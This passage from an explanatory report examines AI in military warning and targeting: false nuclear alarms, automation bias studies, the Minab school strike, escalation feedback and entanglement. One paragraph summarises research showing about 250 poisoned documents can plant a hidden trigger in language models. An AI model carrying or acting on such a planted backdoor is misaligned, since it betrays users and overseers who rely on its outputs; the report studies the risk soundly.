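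This evidence is indirect. Engineering papers show what researchers are working on but reveal little about the rules officers must follow before a launch. The United States is also seeking AI that combines satellite and radar data, and it has kept its dual phenomenology rule. Richter and Tom accept that nobody outside China can judge with high confidence whether it has such a rule. They would see signs of one if China used the combined result only as advice, or assessed each type of sensor with separate software. They have seen few such signs, but a secretive military might not publish them.

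### Where machine learning could help

Agahi describes how AI could make warnings more accurate. It could compare a suspected launch's infrared signature with those of earlier launches, and check sensor readings for odd patterns that suggest a fault. It could also sort through satellite, radar and intelligence data faster than people can in a crisis.

The past false alarms support some of these hopes. A classifier with enough examples could probably learn to recognise a falling rocket body or sunlight on clouds. It might have had too few examples to help much at Thule, where the radar had just begun operating, or in 1983, when the Soviet satellites had been in service for only a year. Fault-checking software could have caught the random numbers of June 1980, but so could a simple fixed rule. A better classifier would not have helped much in 1995, because the radar correctly tracked a real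 rocket, but software that searched incoming messages for launch notices might have found Norway's within seconds.

Faster checking of alarms could be AI's largest benefit. In Barrett and colleagues' model of accidental war, faster checking steeply reduces the share of alarms that officers fail to resolve in time. This helps only if leaders use the time saved to think. Some participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop feared that quick analysis would encourage quick decisions instead. They thought AI was most useful where there was plenty of real data, a clear measure of success and a person able to check the result. Sorting thousands of routine tracks a month fits that description quite well, but judging whether a nuclear attack has begun does not.

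### What language models add and leave out

Language models make a different kind of error because they write text instead of sorting signals. A model writes a summary one word or part of a word at a time, picking what is likely to come next given the source and the text so far, so it can write a plausible sentence that is false.

Suppose an analyst reports that two missile launchers may have left their garage, but cloud covered part of the image. A model might summarise this as the launchers having left, dropping both the "may" and the cloud cover. If another model then combined this summary with an ally's report based on the same image, it could state that two sources confirm the movement. A commander would then see one partly obscured image presented as two firm reports. Omitted facts are even harder to notice, because nothing in the summary shows that they are missing.

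*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) measured how often ten models dropped such qualifications in 4,900 summaries. The models' summaries were nearly five times as likely as human ones to make a claim broader than the source supported. In a test by 22 public broadcasters, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 45% of the assistants' answers to questions about the news had at least one significant problem. Models have improved a good deal since then, so current rates may be lower. Intelligence agencies do not publish comparable figures for their own summaries.

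Poisoning works on language models too. Souly and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models of very different sizes. Their trigger only made a model produce gibberish, which a reader would notice at once. A trigger that subtly changed an assessment would be more dangerous, but it might be harder to plant.

An accurate summary of forged evidence will still be wrong. In May 2025, during fighting between India and Pakistan, a fake video showed a Pakistani military spokesman admitting the loss of two fighter jets, and some Indian news outlets repeated it. The next month, someone posing as the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, contacted three foreign ministers and two American politicians, and left some of them AI-generated voice messages. Neither forgery is known to have changed a military decision.

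A forgery would be most dangerous if it coincided with a false alarm. If NORAD still needed only two of its three sources (satellites, radars and intelligence) to declare "high confidence", a forged order in an enemy leader's voice could supply the intelligence and a sensor error could supply the second source. Analysts could expose the forgery by checking it against intercepted communications or their own satellite images, but they might not be able to do so in the few minutes available.

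### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The monitoring group Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 dead, most of them children, while Iranian state media gave a total of 182. The American military had listed the site as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, so the false report of a hostile target came from an error in a database rather than a sensor.

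Outdated data is the best-supported cause of the Minab school strike. Evidence of it was emerging within about a week, according to KEYT, a Californian broadcaster. Much of the detail comes from a Bloomberg investigation based on more than two dozen unnamed current and former officials. Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, which retells Bloomberg's findings, reports that the school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. Walls separated the school from the compound by about 2017, and commercial satellite images from 2018 showed bright paint and a football pitch. An analyst noted changes at the site in 2019 in a system that was not linked to the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as military.

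Targeting staff also used a satellite image that was seven years old and did not show the school, according to a New York Times report cited in NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*. An image from about 2019 should have shown the walls and the pitch, so the image may have been older than reported, or its users may have missed what was in it.

AI's role in the Iran school strike is unproven. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude, an Anthropic language model built into Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. No public evidence shows that the school was one of them, or that any model misread an image of it. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former military officials who thought the compound had probably been on a target list people had compiled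 over decades. He argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since even an internet search could have revealed the school.

Bloomberg's later findings suggest that Maven played a less direct role. Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry said some staff at Central Command had trusted Maven too much and expected it to spot outdated or contradictory intelligence. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the quality of the data in Maven or for spotting flaws in it, and that nothing showed its software had caused the strike. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that, after the strike, the company added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. If so, Maven probably lacked these checks at the time of the strike, although some staff relied on it to make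 them.

Another account is more favourable to the software. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform had displayed alerts to re-verify old intelligence, but that officials had ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. Both accounts could be true if the alerts showed only that the intelligence was old, and staff relied on Maven to check whether it was wrong.

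The Pentagon's report on the Iran school strike could settle much of this, but in October 2026 officials planned to withhold it until after the November elections at the earliest, according to *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* in The Straits Times. A UN-backed mission has found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was indiscriminate and therefore a war crime.

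Speed may have mattered more than any error in the software. Zee News reports that Maven helped cut much of the work of preparing proposed target lists from hours to minutes. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams, which had lost staff to cuts, reviewed the Minab site beforehand. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) cites former officials who said that the AI systems in the war had largely worked as programmed, but that their users may have been unable to keep up.

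## When do operators trust a wrong machine, and when do they overrule it?

The Central Command staff who reportedly expected Maven to spot outdated intelligence may have shown automation bias by trusting the software too readily. If so, the mistake would have been hard to notice, because they could have made it without any false information on the screen, just by taking the lack of a warning to mean that the target was sound.

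People who trust a machine too much can overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it, which psychologists call an error of omission. They can also make an error of commission by acting on a wrong output, as when a Patriot crew fires at an aircraft because the software has labelled it a missile. Other people trust a machine too little. Those with algorithm aversion reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is more reliable than their own judgement. Alarm fatigue sets in when so many alarms prove false that people stop responding, even to the real ones.

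### Errors in the simulated cockpit

Much of the early evidence comes from flight simulators. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave 80 students a simplified flying task that included watching a set of gauges. Half of them also had a computer that monitored the gauges and prompted them to act. The researchers told them that the gauges were always right but the computer was sometimes wrong. When the computer failed to flag a problem, these students noticed the problem only 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without the computer. When the computer recommended something the gauges contradicted, students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time.

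Professional pilots made the same errors. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) tested 25 airline pilots, who missed roughly half of the problems that the automation did not report. Every pilot who received a false engine-fire message shut down the engine, although the other instruments showed no fire. Shutting down one engine is a fairly low-risk precaution, so their response is weak evidence of whether a crew would fire a weapon. More worryingly, about two-thirds of the pilots later remembered at least one other sign of fire that had not been there, so a person who believes an alarm may sincerely report having confirmed it.

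Trust also depends on the machine's record. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had students fly a simulator while software monitored the engines and occasionally missed a fault. Students caught about a third of the misses when the software's reliability stayed constant, but about four-fifths when it alternated between high and low. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review of many studies which also found that people made more of these errors with consistently accurate automation. This supports the worry that if false alarms became rarer, officers would be more likely to believe each one, though a short session in a simulator is very different from years of operating a warning system.

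### When alarms teach people to ignore them

Frequent false alarms make operators less likely to respond. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) interrupted students with alarms of varying reliability and found that about nine in ten matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were real. If a quarter were real, they responded to about a quarter. This is a poor strategy when missing a real alarm could do serious harm, because a person who can't tell real alarms from false ones will ignore about three-quarters of the real ones.

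The Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine of the 1980s, required a person to confirm each restart. It stopped so often with unclear error messages that its operators got used to pressing a key to continue and no longer treated this as a decision. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) describes how one operator restarted it several times during a real fault and unknowingly gave repeated overdoses.

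Alarm fatigue is not inevitable. Wickens and colleagues (2009) studied 497 collision warnings at American air traffic control centres, nearly half of them false. Controllers at centres with more false warnings were no more likely to ignore real ones. They could see the aircraft on their own radar and had often begun to act before the warning sounded. A missile-warning officer has much less information beyond the system's own data. The same crew could also dismiss alarms from a noisy sensor while trusting too readily a fusion display that has never been wrong.

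### Friend or foe in ten seconds

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how much people rely on advice in a military task. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to judge from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, each person had 7 or 10 seconds to judge each of ten aircraft, with some features hidden. In most rounds, they then saw a second answer, which they believed came from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their own. The second answer was right or wrong at random.

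People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among those with a moderate amount and fell to 16% among those with the most. The researchers see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. Changing an answer wasn't necessarily an error, since the advice was often right. The factors in the researchers' models explained less than 2% of the variation in who switched after AI advice, so a person's background in AI would do little to predict their choice.

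Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier experiment. After adjusting for differences such as skill in the practice rounds, they estimated that when the AI was wrong, cadets switched to the wrong answer 8.3% of the time and the public did so 18.2% of the time. The unadjusted figures, 3.9% and 9.0%, are lower because they also count rounds in which the AI was right.

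The researchers suggest that military education and training in AI may explain the difference. But they did not assign anyone to training at random, and the two groups differed in other ways. The cadets took the test in 2025, when chatbots were familiar, and the public took it in 2022. The cadets also got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, barely better than chance. Neither group was making the decision in combat.

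Both groups also appeared to reject correct advice about 45% of the time, and the researchers conclude that people were more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. That conclusion looks doubtful. The researchers analysed 516 cadet rounds, almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which cadets received any AI advice, so the 45% seems to include people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it.

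The experiment could not test errors of omission, such as the reported over-reliance on Maven, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice. Other recent studies of American military personnel have mostly measured attitudes. According to Kahn and colleagues, some groups in those studies trusted AI in theory but were conservative about how the military should use it.

### What makes people rely on a machine

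People rely on a machine more when the task is hard. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people switched their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds had both tighter time limits and more hidden features, so the result does not show how much of the effect came from time pressure alone. People who had done well in practice relied on the AI less. Those with a perfect practice score switched 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got every practice round wrong.

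Workload matters at least as much. Parasuraman's students missed the software's failures when they also had to fly the aircraft and manage its fuel, but caught nearly all of them when they only had to watch the engines. This is a problem for armed forces, which buy such software largely for people who are too busy to do the work themselves.

People are also more likely to follow an adviser described as well tested. Telling the public that an AI adviser had been extensively tested, rather than was still being tested, raised switching after its advice by less than two percentage points. Cadets responded more strongly, switching 8.5% of the time when the adviser, human or AI, was described as well tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. Their stronger response is sensible if the description is accurate, but a misleading claim about a system's testing could do more harm among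 trained users.

People's existing beliefs may matter more than what the screen shows. *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) describes a workshop held by the European Leadership Network, a think tank. Groups that included former military advisers, analysts and behavioural scientists worked through the same simulated nuclear crisis three times. The first round had only ordinary intelligence and diplomacy. The second added deepfakes and cyberattacks, and the third also added software that pointed out where bias might affect a decision.

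Participants tended to accept the AI's output when it matched their own view and disregard it when it didn't. One said, "It confirmed what we were already thinking." More advice can only make such a group more certain. Graphs and confidence intervals also made the output seem credible to people who did not know how the software produced it.

These findings are impressions, and many concern how participants thought real leaders would behave. The organisers did not measure the size of any effect. Every group also played the rounds in the same order, so any improvement in the third round could have come from the bias warnings or from knowing the scenario better.

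Experience seems to protect against some errors and not others. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* describes research in which less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow an AI's reading of a mammogram. But it notes that in Mosier's study of airline pilots, the more experienced pilots made more errors of omission. Perhaps long experience teaches people which outputs to doubt, but also gives them less reason to check when the machine reports nothing.

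Accountability can reduce errors. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) studied 181 students and told some of them that they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Those students made fewer errors of both kinds, but making students answerable for other parts of the task did not help. In air defence or nuclear warning, the effect of accountability depends heavily on which mistake people expect to be blamed for. Participants in the European workshop thought leaders would find it harder to defend failing to act on a real threat than overreacting to a false one. If so, accountability could make leaders more willing to believe an alarm.

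### Patriot and Aegis

Organisations also influence how far their crews trust a machine. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compared the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis. The systems have a similar range of manual and automatic modes, but each service taught its crews to use them very differently.

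| | Patriot (Army) | Aegis (Navy) |
|---|---|---|
| Usual practice | Automatic engagement was the default in 2002 guidance | Several sailors help identify a track, even when the software can do it |
| Training | Rote drills, with little practice at judgement | Warnings that equipment may be faulty, and constant study |
| Attitude it encouraged | React quickly and trust the system | The crew is responsible for the decision |

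When Patriot entered service in 1984, its guidance told crews not to use automatic mode. Hawley (2017), who worked with air-defence systems as an Army psychologist for more than 35 years, explains in *Patriot Wars* that engineers had adapted the mode from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot had to work lower down, where there is much more to confuse with a missile. In the 1991 Gulf War, however, crews needed automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles, which flew too fast for people to manage each step. The Army was very pleased with Patriot and kept using the mode after the war. Hawley warned against this in 1992 but could not persuade the people responsible for the system and its training.

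After Patriot shot down the British Tornado in 2003, commanders kept batteries in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that someone could check again before anything fired. This safeguard failed ten days later, when an officer's order to ready the launchers led to the shooting down of the F/A-18. In automatic mode, the crew could do little to influence an engagement except stop it. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the missile after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

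The general in charge of the Army's air-defence school later asked how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The crews needed practice at noticing when the machine was wrong, so longer drills in the same routine would not solve the problem.

The Navy's doubts about its equipment did not necessarily make its crews slower to fire. A 1991 training manual warned that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft might not be working, but it also told sailors that if time was short and no correct reply came, they "must assume that the contact is an enemy". A sailor who followed that rule could shoot down a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder, even while distrusting the equipment.

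The Vincennes shootdown was closer to a mixture of automation bias and human error than to algorithm aversion. Aegis had correct data on the aircraft but did not identify it as an airliner, and some of the crew misread that data while trusting the separate IFF display. Kahn and colleagues' cadet study treats the shootdown as a case of algorithm aversion, in which Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected that identification, but the Navy's investigation does not support this reading.

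The comparison between the services is useful but rests on a few accidents and on unclassified documents. It can't separate the effects of training and mission, because ballistic missiles leave Patriot crews little choice but to rely on automation. The Navy's approach also hasn't prevented further mistakes. The month after the study appeared, the crew of the Aegis cruiser Gettysburg shot down an American jet.

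### When a human in the loop is a safeguard

A system with a human in the loop cannot act until a person approves. This prevents errors only if the person can recognise a bad recommendation and refuse it. They need evidence that does not come from the machine, time to consider it, an understanding of the machine's weaknesses, and the authority to refuse. Without these, approval becomes a formality. Breaking Defense quotes Hawley's conclusion that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

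| Condition | Petrov, 1983 | Vincennes, 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evidence | Little: no missile visible in the images, and an attack that seemed too small | Available, such as another ship's track, but not used |
| Time | Minutes, with no need to fire anything himself | About four minutes, during a gun battle |
| Competence | Knew the new system well enough to doubt it | Trained crew, but some misread or did not check the data |
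| Authority to refuse | Could report a false alarm; others would decide on a launch | The captain could hold fire; a subordinate's doubt had little effect |

Petrov met these conditions only in part. His strongest reason for doubting the alarm was that it showed so few missiles, and he would not have had that reason if the fault had produced hundreds. His success is also weaker evidence for human judgement than it seems. Nearly all alarms are false, so an officer who rejected every one would have done just as well that night, and nobody knows whether Petrov would have recognised a real attack.

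Rogers had full authority to hold fire, and his ship had better data than Petrov did, but the data reached him through people who already believed they were facing a fighter. Involving more people would not necessarily have helped. Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews in a simulator made about as many automation errors as people working alone.

Independent evidence may be the hardest condition for a national leader to meet. Shanahan warns that in a crisis there may be no time to ask how AI shaped the intelligence. A president could then believe that an intelligence summary confirmed a satellite warning when both relied on the same faulty model. A pledge that a human will make the final decision does not solve this problem.

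### Would less human judgement be safer?

Defenders of automation reply that people cause plenty of errors on their own, and in air defence their case is strong. Rogers might have held fire if he had relied on the computer's data alone, and the Iranian operator who shot down flight 752 broke a rule that software could have enforced. People can also raise false alarms when no sensor has detected anything. In January 2018 a state employee in Hawaii sent the public a warning of an incoming ballistic missile. Kahn and colleagues, in their study of Patriot and Aegis, blame a confusing menu, but a federal inquiry found that the employee had mistaken a drill for a real attack.

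Commercial flying has also become safer as airlines have automated more of it. But pilots who rarely fly by hand may be out of practice when the automation fails. In 2009 ice disrupted the speed readings on Air France flight 447 and the autopilot switched off. The crew then stalled the aircraft, failed to recognise the stall despite repeated warnings, and crashed into the Atlantic. Shanahan accepts that people will always be highly fallible, but he doesn't think this makes AI the right answer in every case.

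The value of a human check depends on how many of the machine's errors the operator catches and how many new ones the operator adds. Suppose a system flags 100 real attackers and, by mistake, 100 friendly aircraft. An attentive operator who rejects 60 of the mistaken flags and 5 of the correct ones prevents 60 wrongful shots but lets 5 attackers through. An operator with strong automation bias might reject only 5 of the mistaken flags, so the check would achieve little. One worn down by false alarms might reject 90 of the mistaken flags but also 50 of the correct ones.

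Whether an operator does less harm by trusting the machine or overruling it depends on how much harm a missed attack would do. A single missed attacker could sink a ship. In nuclear warning, launching early would not stop the warheads already on their way. A country whose submarines can survive a first strike could still retaliate if an operator wrongly dismissed a real warning, but it could not recall missiles launched because of a false one. The case for letting a person overrule the machine is therefore much stronger in nuclear warning, provided that leaders do not feel they must launch before their missiles are destroyed.

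## How can one side's reaction to an error provoke the other?

A person who overrules a false alarm may prevent a launch, but by then their side's forces may already have taken precautions that the enemy can see.

Suppose a fault in country A's warning system reports missiles from country B. A's bomber crews start their engines and its airborne command post takes off. B's commanders see this on their sensors. They know they have launched nothing, so they may conclude that A is preparing to strike first, and they put their own forces on alert. A's analysts then see B getting ready for war shortly after a warning of attack, which makes the warning more believable.

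Suppose a false alarm leads country A to take precautions, and country B responds by putting its own forces on alert. A's officers could check every sensor and correctly find that B's forces were on alert. But this would not be independent evidence of an attack, because A's false alarm caused it. If A followed NORAD's old rule that two kinds of evidence were enough, it could mistake B's reaction for the second kind.

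According to the National Security Archive, American reporters asked in June 1980 whether a "chain reaction" could start if Soviet duty officers saw the American alert on their own warning systems. A defence official would not rule it out and said he hoped the Soviets had "the safeguards we do".

### When a disturbance dies out

A simple model shows when this feedback would grow. In it, countries A and B each have an alert level, which is 0 in normal peacetime and rises as more forces get ready to fight. Whenever B's level rises, A raises its own by *a* times as much. Whenever A's level rises, B raises its own by *b* times as much. If a false alarm raises A's level by 10, B adds 10 × *b*, then A adds 10 × *b* × *a*, and so on. Each round trip multiplies the increase by *a* × *b*, so the increases grow if *a* × *b* is greater than 1.

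| | Both cautious (*a* = 0.6, *b* = 0.6) | A jumpy, B calm (*a* = 1.5, *b* = 0.5) | Both jumpy (*a* = 1.2, *b* = 1.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product, *a* × *b* | 0.36 | 0.75 | 1.44 |
| False alarm raises A's level by | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B responds with | 6 | 5 | 12 |
| A adds | 3.6 | 7.5 | 14.4 |
| B adds | 2.2 | 3.8 | 17.3 |
| A adds | 1.3 | 5.6 | 20.7 |
| A's total rise in the end | 15.6 | 40 | No limit |

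If *a* × *b* is below 1, each round trip adds less than the one before, and A's total rise settles at 10 ÷ (1 − *a* × *b*). If it is above 1, each round trip adds more, and both countries keep raising their alert until one of them stops or there are no more forces to ready.

One calm side can therefore be enough to stop the escalation. In the middle column, A overreacts to everything B does, but the disturbance still dies out because B responds so weakly. If B doesn't respond at all, the exchange ends at once. But a product just below 1 is still dangerous. At 0.9, A's alert level rises ten times as much as it would from the false alarm alone. If a crisis then made both sides only 6% more responsive, the product would pass 1.

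Nobody has measured these factors for any pair of countries, and real governments are less mechanical than the model. They may miss a small precaution or ignore one they have seen many times. They can also stand their forces down once they find the error. The model is useful mainly for showing that the danger depends on how both sides respond, so a country cannot judge the risk from its own procedures alone.

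### How speed cuts the time to step in

Faster responses give people less time to stop a disturbance, though they do not affect whether it grows. In the right-hand column, A's increase exceeds ten times the original on the seventh round trip. Reaching that point takes seven hours if each country needs 30 minutes to notice and respond, but seven minutes if software cuts that to 30 seconds.

On 3 June 1980, NORAD's last conference ended about half an hour after the first alarm. By then, B would only just be making its first response at the slower pace. At the faster pace, the two sides would have had time for 30 round trips, and both countries' forces would have reached their highest alert long before the conference ended.

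Automation could also make each response larger. An officer might wait for an explanation before dispersing missiles, whereas a program following a fixed rule would respond every time. But engineers could also write a rule that delays the response, and software that traced a fault in seconds would help A cancel its precautions before B reacted. Automation is therefore most dangerous when it speeds up the response but not the search for the error. That could easily happen, because officers checking an alarm may have to wait to see whether a missile comes over a radar's horizon, or telephone another command post.

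SIPRI is concerned that AI outside nuclear forces could have the same effect. If it helps conventional commanders detect threats and coordinate a response faster, nuclear decision-makers will have less time to work out what is happening.

### Moscow's protest in 1979

In November 1979, test data showing a simulated attack caused a false alarm at NORAD. Four days later, the Soviet ambassador brought Brezhnev's protest to Washington. Brezhnev was disturbed by reports that nobody had told Carter or his defence secretary about the alarm at the time. In the full message, which the National Security Archive has published, he warned that the world could find itself "on the brink of a precipice without the knowledge of the President".

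It is unclear whether Soviet intelligence had detected the American alert or Moscow had read about it in the press. The documents contain no record of a Soviet alert in return. The protest came four days later, far too late to make a false alarm that lasted minutes look real. The episode shows that a false alarm can worry the other side, but it isn't an example of the military feedback in the model.

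The diplomatic exchange became more hostile. In *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, Odom dismissed the Soviet message as the start of a propaganda campaign and recommended a sharp reply. NATO was about to decide whether to base new American nuclear missiles in Europe, and the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979) prepared diplomats to warn allies that Moscow might use the incident to weaken support for the missiles.

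Marshal Shulman, the State Department adviser who had complained of complacency, thought Brezhnev's protest was understandable. In a memo held by the National Security Archive, he asked whether Washington wouldn't be concerned if a similar Soviet false alert had sent up a dozen planes. The Carter administration nevertheless called Brezhnev's message "inaccurate and unacceptable". Moscow answered that it had raised the matter out of "profound and natural concern".

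Odom and Shulman could both have been right, since a government can exploit a danger that also frightens it. The Soviet ambassador asked about the alarms of June 1980 too, and Secretary of State Edmund Muskie assured him that human judgement kept false signals from creating a danger of war. But Muskie could speak only for American officers judging their own sensors, not for the Soviet officers who would have had to judge why American bombers were starting their engines.

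### RYaN and Able Archer

In 1981 the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, began an effort to detect preparations for a surprise nuclear attack. It became known as RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), the secret review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that warned of a "hair trigger", describes a KGB computer model at the centre of the effort. The model was meant to compare the two sides' strength and warn when the Soviet position had become so weak that striking first might be justified.

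*Software Once Led Us to the Precipice of Nuclear War* (Blank, 2021) puts the number of military, political and economic factors in the model at 40,000. They included 292 signs for agents abroad to watch for. The Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War* says many of these concerned offices in Washington and the White House car park. *The War Scare That Wasn't* (Simon Miles, 2020) lists others, such as big blood drives, museums closing to evacuate their collections and the mass slaughter of livestock.

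Many such signs have innocent causes. If each of the 292 had a 5% chance of appearing on an ordinary day, agents would report about 15 a day even when nobody was planning an attack. The Board thought a "self-reinforcing cycle" had developed, in which anxious leaders demanded more reports and the reports made them more anxious. A government's alarm could then grow without any response from the other side.

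From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer, a yearly exercise in which its headquarters practised the release of nuclear weapons. According to the Board, the Soviet Union put its air forces in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert and took other steps previously seen only in real crises. Nukewatch's *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets* quotes Leonard Perroots, then a senior American air force intelligence officer in Europe, who recalled that photographs on 9 November showed fully armed Soviet fighters on air-defence alert at an East German base.

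Perroots advised against raising American readiness in return, and the exercise ended without incident. In the model's terms, the American response factor was zero. The Board thought the officers in charge had acted correctly, but "out of instinct, not informed guidance". Nobody had told them that Soviet thinking might have changed, so another officer could reasonably have matched the Soviet alert.

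Blank blames Soviet software for bringing the superpowers close to accidental war. Miles makes a strong case against this. He found in the archives of former Soviet allies that RYaN was still a research project at a KGB institute in 1983. A month before Able Archer, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence said that the "central and fundamental decisions" about it had not yet been made. The KGB's catalogue of the 292 signs dates from November 1984, and Miles writes that the final list came only in 1986.

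Soviet and East German officials also doubted that computers could do the job. The head of East Germany's foreign intelligence called RYaN a "burdensome waste of time". Vadim Zagladin, a senior Communist Party official, pointed out that American computers had mistaken geese and forest fires for attacks, and argued that Moscow should be just as sceptical of its own computers. News of the American false alarms seems to have encouraged him to be cautious.

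Miles also disputes that Soviet leaders thought Able Archer might hide a real attack. That claim relies heavily on Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain. Soviet-bloc intelligence had watched similar exercises in earlier years and understood what they were for. Yuri Andropov, who led the Soviet Union in 1983, had told the head of the East German secret police in 1981 that the United States was preparing for war but was "not willing to start a war". Russian memoirs of the period pass over the exercise and treat the shooting down of the Korean airliner in September 1983 as the most dangerous moment.

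The opposing evidence is also incomplete. The Board relied on a defector, intercepted communications and other intelligence, and, as The World notes, had no access to Soviet archives. Miles had documents from the Soviet side, but the KGB's archives remain largely closed. A CIA study (1997) concluded that Soviet fears in the early 1980s were probably genuine, although this doesn't mean that anyone expected an attack that week.

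There is better evidence for the Soviet air alert than for its cause. Perroots recalled that Soviet aircraft had already not flown for a week when the armed fighters were noticed, which suggests that some of the changes began before Able Archer. These changes could have been a reaction to the larger series of NATO exercises that autumn, or a routine precaution. Able Archer is therefore reasonable evidence that one side's exercise can contribute to the other's alert, but poor evidence that the Soviet Union nearly launched a first strike or that a computer brought it closer to doing so.

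### A real missile fired by mistake

In 2022 India accidentally launched a BrahMos missile, which landed in Pakistan. The incident did not escalate, even though both countries have nuclear weapons and have fought each other several times.

Pakistan's leaders had to judge whether India had meant to fire the missile. A better warning system would not have solved this problem, because radar cannot measure intent. Even two independent sensors could only have shown that the missile was real.

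Pakistan's restraint is encouraging because the incident involved rivals, unlike most of the mistaken shots at aircraft. But this was one missile on one occasion. Pakistan would have found the launch much harder to accept as an accident if it had happened during fighting or if a fault had fired several missiles. Neighbours have less time to decide how to respond, but SIPRI notes that a government may hesitate to use nuclear weapons when the fallout could reach its own people.

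### How far the stock market comparison goes

The defence analyst Paul Scharre and others have compared the danger of automated escalation with the American stock market crash of 2010. A trading program that sells when prices fall pushes them lower, which can lead other programs to sell. Prices can collapse faster than anyone can find out why, even if every program is working as its owner intended.

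Several parts of the comparison also apply to armed forces. Testing one side's software by itself would not reveal how it interacts with a rival's, and rivals have good reason to keep their software secret. Each system could pass all its tests even if the product of the two response factors was above 1. A person could supervise every decision on one side and still not notice the pattern those decisions formed.

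Only some weapons can act at computer speed. Computers can exchange cyberattacks or jam radios in fractions of a second, but bombers need minutes to take off and submarines need much longer to leave port. These delays give people time to step in. Governments could lose part of that time if they delegated quick decisions to drones, missile defences or cyber weapons.

The most important difference is that an exchange can halt trading for everyone, which in the model would set both factors to zero at the same time. No authority can do that to two hostile armed forces, so each government would have to hold back without knowing whether the other was doing the same, unless they could agree on it quickly, for instance over a hotline. A trader also loses little by pausing if everyone has to stop, but a commander who pauses alone could lose forces to a real attack.

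Losses in a market are also easier to undo than a missile strike. The crash is therefore good evidence that automated systems can react to each other in harmful ways, but much weaker evidence of how likely a war is. States do not have to keep responding to each other as traders do, and they have usually waited when an event was ambiguous.

### When one system serves two kinds of war

Waiting is harder when the event may have damaged a country's ability to retaliate. In a 2018 article that SIPRI cites, the nuclear policy scholar James Acton argued that the vulnerability of command-and-control systems makes an inadvertent nuclear war more likely. The danger comes from what he called entanglement, in which conventional and nuclear forces rely on the same systems.

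According to SIPRI, American warning satellites detect conventional missiles as well as nuclear ones, and their warnings can activate missile defences. An enemy about to fire conventional missiles at an American base would therefore have good reason to disable the satellites. The United States would then lose part of its warning of nuclear attack. It might put its nuclear forces on alert as a precaution, and the enemy, who had intended only a conventional strike, could see that as preparation to use them.

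A state's own movements can cause the same confusion. The United States uses nuclear-capable stealth bombers for conventional attacks on ships, so an observer who saw them take off could not be sure whether their mission was nuclear or conventional.

Entanglement also makes false alarms more dangerous. If a warning satellite failed during a conventional war, its operators could easily suspect an attack, as NORAD would have done in a nuclear crisis. The enemy, having done nothing, would not know why American forces were suddenly on alert.

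SIPRI expects AI to worsen the problem if it makes attacks on shared systems seem more likely to succeed, whether or not they are. A government that believed a rival's AI could find its hidden missile launchers would have more reason to react to any unusual activity. In the model, that belief would raise the government's response factor before anyone had fired a shot.

Acton argues persuasively about how a government could misread such an attack, but he does not establish how often one would. The victim would probably know that its satellites also had a conventional use, and could wait for other evidence. Whether it waited would depend on how much of its warning system still worked and how badly the conventional war was going.

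### Has a war ever begun by accident?

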